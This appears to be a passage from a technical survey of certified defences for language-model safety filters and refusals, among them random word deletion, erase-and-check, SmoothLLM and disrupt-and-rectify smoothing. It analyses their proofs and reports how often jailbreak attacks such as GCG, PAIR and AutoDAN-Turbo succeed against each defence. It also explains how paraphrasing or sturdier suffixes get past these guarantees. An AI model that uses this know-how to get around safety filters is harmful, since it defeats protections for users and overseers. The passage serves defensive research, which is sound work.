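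This restores a realistic limit and allows a comparison with what the assistant would have done without the review. But the answer should sometimes change, because an honest review saying that the kettle leaks ought to affect it. A certificate makes more sense for specific actions, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, because no review should cause the assistant to take them and a program can check whether it did. Rando and colleagues agree that success is often easier to measure for prompt injections than for jailbreaks.

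They still regard these attackers as unbounded too, because almost any material a model reads could carry an attack, and the interaction may continue over many steps. Whether a bound is realistic depends on the system. A word limit on reviews is enforceable, but an assistant that browses the web may read entire pages written by an attacker. A guarantee against a 50-word insertion must also hold for every possible text of that length, and such an insertion is a much larger change than the two substitutions in the earlier example.

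### Images and mixed inputs

Many language models also accept images, which are continuous, so the usual norms and Gaussian noise apply directly. Delattre and Cao report that tiny pixel changes can defeat the safety training of such models. A certificate is useful when the image comes from a camera or a third party and the attacker can alter it only slightly. But a user who uploads an image to misuse the model can choose any image, so a guarantee about small changes does not help, just as it does not help with a freely written prompt.

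Delattre, Wu and colleagues prove that separate guarantees for a picture and its text don't generally combine into a joint one. They consider memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless but their combination is not. Suppose 90% of noisy copies of a meme get the label "unsafe". Changing the caption might affect the visible words in a quarter of the copies, which could lower the share to 65%. Moving the picture by one standard deviation of the noise could lower it from 90% to 61%. Either change alone leaves a majority labeled "unsafe", but together they could lower the share to 41%.

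Their joint certificate limits both changes at once by calculating the worst case for the combined noise. It suits a filter that looks for slightly altered copies of known harmful memes, where the known meme serves as the original. The guarantee does not cover a heavily cropped picture or a new meme with the same message.

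## Trials of certified defences for language models

Researchers have tried to certify text classifications, safety filters' verdicts on prompts, and chatbots' refusals. The best proofs for classifications and verdicts hold against any attack within a stated number of edits, but most proofs for refusals assume the attack has a particular weakness.

### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can work on text by deleting words instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a program deletes each word with probability 0.9, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times to get a vote. The winning class gets a share p_A = 0.95 of the votes. An attacker then replaces r words.

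Now imagine deleting the same positions from the original text and the altered one. The remainders are identical whenever the deletions include all r replaced words, which happens with probability 0.9^r. The votes can differ only in the other cases, so the winning class keeps at least

$$p_A - (1 - 0.9^r).$$

For r = 5 this is 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54, which is still a majority. For r = 6 it is 0.48, so the certificate covers up to five replaced words.

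Adding words does slightly less damage than replacing them. When the program deletes all r added words, what remains is a random fragment of the original, so the winner keeps at least 0.9^r × 0.95 of the votes, which is a majority for up to six added words. Removing words does even less damage. The shortened text produces the same fragments as the original does when the program happens to delete those r words, which occurs in a share 0.9^r of cases. At worst, all the wrong votes, 5% of the total, fall among these cases, so the wrong share is at most 0.05/0.9^r, which stays below one half for up to 21 removed words. No mix of edits does more damage than the same number of replacements, so the certificate covers any five edits. However, the classifier has to be right 95% of the time while seeing only a tenth of the words, which is difficult.

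Deleting a fixed 90% of words leaves two words of a 20-word text but 50 of a 500-word text, which may be more than the classifier needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. An attacker who adds or removes words then also changes the deletion rate, so the simple formulas for a fixed rate no longer apply. The proof instead compares the original and altered texts, each at its own deletion rate, and the program checks every combination of added, removed and replaced words up to the radius it certifies. The guarantee covers any attack within that radius, with a failure probability of 5% per text.

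The table gives their results with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to classify texts with words missing. The deletion rates are for texts of average length or shorter, and a misclassified text counts as having radius zero.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy at 90% deletion | Mean radius | Accuracy at 95% deletion | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
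| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 48.4% | 1.41 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 85.3% | 4.26 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 96.2% | 9.64 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 97.7% | 11.58 |

Spam evidently contains so many clues that a classifier can identify it from a few scattered words, whereas the exact star rating of a review can depend on one phrase. The classifier must run 5,000 times for each text, which took two to four seconds on one A100 processor.

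A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best deletion rate for each range of text lengths. It reached a mean radius of 12.35 on spam, compared with 5.03 for an earlier method with a fixed rate of 90%. Much of that gain may come from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate, since raising AdaptDel's minimum rate from 90% to 95% nearly doubled its radius on the same task. Huang and colleagues report that the certified region contains up to 10³⁰ times as many texts as before. Each further edit multiplies the number of texts by a large factor, so this increase corresponds to only a few more words.

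### A Lipschitz bound for character edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Changing "kettle" to "kettles" takes one edit. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, gave the first method for computing the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional text classifier with respect to this distance. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains. This makes the whole classifier 1-Lipschitz, and a single run of the classifier gives both the class and the certified radius.

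The certificate holds against any edits within the radius and requires no sampling. The method is also about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. But the certified radii are tiny. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the classifier certified 38.80% of articles at a distance of one character and 13.93% at two. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that gave every article the same topic would have 25% certified accuracy at any distance. The method works only for convolutional networks, and Huang and colleagues note that its accuracy and guarantees are well below those of smoothing.

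### Synonyms and clusters

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to certify a class label against replaced words while keeping the noisy copies readable. A language model first cuts the text down to its most informative words. Their method then hides some of these at random, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. The formula for the certified radius is the usual one for hidden words, but multiplies the attacker's possible effect on each class's vote by a factor γ of at most 1.

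That formula assumes that a hidden word can't influence the vote, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. Suppose the program hides half the words in each copy, and the classifier's answer depends entirely on one word. If the attacker replaces that word with its opposite, half the copies contain the new word and the other half contain synonyms of it, so every vote can change, while the formula allows for at most half of them to change. The formula would be valid if the program used only the visible words to choose what replaces each hidden word.

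Counting only the largest group also lets an attack change which copies are counted, a problem that Khilji and colleagues found with filtered votes on images. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping enlarges the computed radius if it raises the winner's share, but not that the formula still holds for the filtered votes. The radius is also measured in edits to the shortened text, and one edit to the original could change several of the words that the language model keeps. CluCERT's radii are therefore estimates of robustness, not certificates for the text that a user submits.

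### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

A safety filter needs a certificate mainly for harmful prompts, because attackers try to get them labelled safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides such a certificate against added tokens. It uses erase-and-check, described in the previous section, which blocks a prompt if the filter labels the prompt or any shortened version of it harmful.

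One of those versions is the original request, provided that the attacker added no more tokens than the method erases. So if the filter detects 95% of plain harmful prompts, a method that erases up to d tokens from the end detects at least 95% of the same prompts with suffixes of up to d tokens. The defender doesn't need to know which part of a prompt is the suffix, or whether there is one. The guarantee holds however the attacker found the suffix, as long as the original request is left intact.

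The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 30 tokens, additions included, covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for each length from 0 to 20. Covering one unbroken block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt takes 411. If the attacker may scatter d tokens through the prompt, the method has to try every set of up to d positions, which takes

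$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{30}{i}$$

checks. This is 4,526 for three tokens and about 1.05 billion for 20. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues call the running time the method's main limitation.

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter labels every version safe. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts independently, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts and 411 would block 98%. Real errors overlap, so the true rates would be lower, but accuracy on safe prompts did fall as the method erased more tokens, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. Erasing can also turn a harmless prompt into a forbidden one. In the earlier example, where a shop's assistant must not discuss its rival Marlow's, a customer might write "Is Marlow's cheaper? Never mind, just show me your kettles." Erasing the last seven words leaves a question the assistant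 must refuse.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured how erase-and-check affects ordinary use with a benchmark of 541 harmless instructions. The defence reduced the share that GPT-3.5-turbo followed correctly from 63.2% to 47.2%, and the share that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 followed correctly from 61.6% to 34.4%.

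### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 to protect the model that writes the reply. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. A judge decides which replies comply with a harmful request, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The method relies on the fact that machine-optimised attack suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change.

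SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that adversarial suffixes are fragile in this way. A suffix is "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. For example, if a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, an average of ten changes fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8%. If k is 6, the attack therefore fails on each copy with at least that probability, and it almost always fails on a majority of several copies.

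Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters, and found that it doesn't hold. Attacks became less successful gradually as more characters changed. For random changes to suffixes against Llama 2, the fitted success rate after k changes was

$$0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. When the defence changed a block of consecutive characters instead, the fitted rate levelled off at 4.3%.

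They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds on at most a share ε of copies with k or more changed characters. The first curve falls below 5% at six characters, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. In the example, each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggested ten copies to reach a 95% chance of a successful defence, but their formula gives 98.6% with only three. For the second curve, ε = 0.05 would require 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that the defence changes in the example.

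These probabilities are too optimistic because the curve averages many attacks, while the theorem applies only if each attack stays within its limit. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the rest survive none. The average success rate is 5%, as the theorem requires, but voting doesn't help against the suffixes that survive. The defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses, whereas the formula predicts failure on fewer than 0.01% with ten copies.

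Both versions of SmoothLLM's guarantee also apply only to fragile attacks, and the defender can't ensure that an attack will be fragile. Neither version covers an attacker who finds a sturdier prompt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their assumption needs testing for each type of attack and model. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

The next table gives Lin, Niu and colleagues' results for Vicuna. The first three columns show how often attacks designed against the undefended model succeeded. GCG adds a suffix, PAIR rewords the whole request, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies. The last column shows the share of harmless instructions that the model followed.

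| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

All three defences work best against added suffixes, which erase-and-check and SmoothLLM were designed to counter. Erase-and-check also stopped most of PAIR's reworded requests, although its guarantee doesn't cover them. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, its success rate rose to 12% against erase-and-check, 60% against SmoothLLM and 22% against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing.

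### Disrupting a prompt and rewriting it

Lin, Niu and colleagues' disrupt-and-rectify smoothing adds a step to SmoothLLM. After changing characters or words at random in copies of the prompt, it repairs each copy, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising. The model then receives ordinary text, which is why its answers to harmless prompts get only slightly worse. With ten copies, a reply took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7.

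The guarantee concerns the probability a that the model refuses a single rewritten copy. If

$$a \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}},$$

then a vote of N copies results in a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the model must refuse each copy at least 88.7% of the time. (They call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough.) This is a standard result about averages of independent trials, and it says nothing about which prompts meet the condition. To find out whether a particular attack does, the defender has to try it. The attacks that succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna don't contradict the theorem, since it makes no promise about prompts whose copies the model often answers.

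Denoised smoothing for images inspired the method, but the analogy does not extend to the proof. For images, the noise itself limits how much an attack can change the vote. Lin, Niu and colleagues derive no such limit for prompts. They derive a minimum amount of disruption by assuming that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the disruption, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and does not require the function to rise.

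### Hiding tokens from the model

Cheng and colleagues' method hides part of the user's text and takes a vote on whether to refuse. It aims to give a worst-case guarantee, but the previous section showed that its condition for certifying a radius is too loose. Correcting the condition removes most of the reported protection.

They recommend showing the model 70% of the user's tokens in each vote. A single replaced token then appears in 70% of the votes, so by the corrected condition the original lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points. No lead can exceed 100, so the corrected certificate doesn't cover even one replaced token, whereas they report a median radius of eight.

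When only 10% of the tokens are visible, a unanimous vote can survive at most six replacements, whereas the reported median radius is 28. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, is 34.2% at that setting, half its accuracy with 70% of the tokens visible. The proof covers only replaced tokens, although the stated threat model also includes insertions and deletions.

The experiments still suggest some practical benefit. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 to judge requests from incomplete prompts, and report that the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence about the attacks they tried and should be assessed like the results of any other empirical defence.

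### Worst-case certificates for random defences

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to certify defences that randomly change a prompt. It applies the worst-case argument behind Gaussian smoothing to separate texts. Finding the worst model consistent with the original result becomes a knapsack problem, which means choosing items of different weights and values to get the most value within a weight limit. If the model must give a definite yes or no for each changed prompt, the worst model can't split a prompt between the two answers, and the bound becomes slightly tighter.

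The proof covers any attack within the permitted distance, but it certifies only that the model doesn't output the word "sure", a common opening of compliant replies. A model can comply without that word, so the certificate doesn't guarantee refusal.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues extend this approach to images and text together with a joint certificate for memes, which holds against any attack within its image and text budgets. They tested it with the LLaVA-Guard filter. The averages below cover 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something about the text, so they overstate the results for a typical meme.

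If the attacker could only append tokens, the joint certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens on average. With one appended token, it also covered image changes of up to 3.76 in l2 norm. If the attacker could edit tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33, so most memes had no protection against even one edit. The difference comes from the noise that certification requires. Randomly replacing a quarter of all tokens reduced the filter's accuracy to about 33%, while replacing a quarter of the appended tokens left it at about 91%. Hiding half of the tokens and half of the picture worked even worse, as the filter labelled only 12% of the copies unsafe on average and certified none of the memes.

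The certified radii for images look large compared with those of image classifiers, mainly because the filter blocks an input if it labels more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies "unsafe". At that threshold, with σ = 1, an input has a certified radius of 3.9 even if the filter labels only half of its noisy copies unsafe. The filter would also block a harmless meme if it mislabelled one noisy copy in 10,000. The false-alarm rate therefore matters as much as the radius, but the published tables do not include it.

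Computing the full range of text and image budgets took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. An attack designed for the smoothed filter broke no certificates in a test on 20 memes, as the theorem predicts.

### How far a paraphrase moves a prompt

Certified radii for text are small compared with the number of word edits that rewording can take. One of Lin, Niu and colleagues' harmless examples is a 16-word request for a letter urging a friend to vote. Their system rewrote it with the same meaning, changing "go and vote" to "participate in the voting process", for instance, and the two versions are ten word edits apart. The two questions about cheaper kettles in the previous section share no words and are 18 edits apart.

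AdaptDel's mean radius on spam is 11.58 words, more than ten, but those messages average 228 words, so the certificate covers changes to about 5% of the text. The paraphrase changed more than half of a 16-word prompt. To certify ten replaced words, random deletion must remove at least 93.3% of the words, even if the vote is unanimous. That leaves about one word of the prompt, and no filter could reliably recognise a harmful request from one word.

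Erase-and-check can cover a suffix longer than the request itself, but it gives no guarantee if the attacker replaces even one word of the request, because no erased version then matches the original. A filter that blocks a prompt when more than 10% of its fragments look harmful can do better than a majority vote. It can delete 80% of the words and still certify ten replacements, provided that every fragment of the original looks harmful. However, each fragment would have only about three words, and the filter would block a harmless request if more than 10% of its fragments looked harmful.
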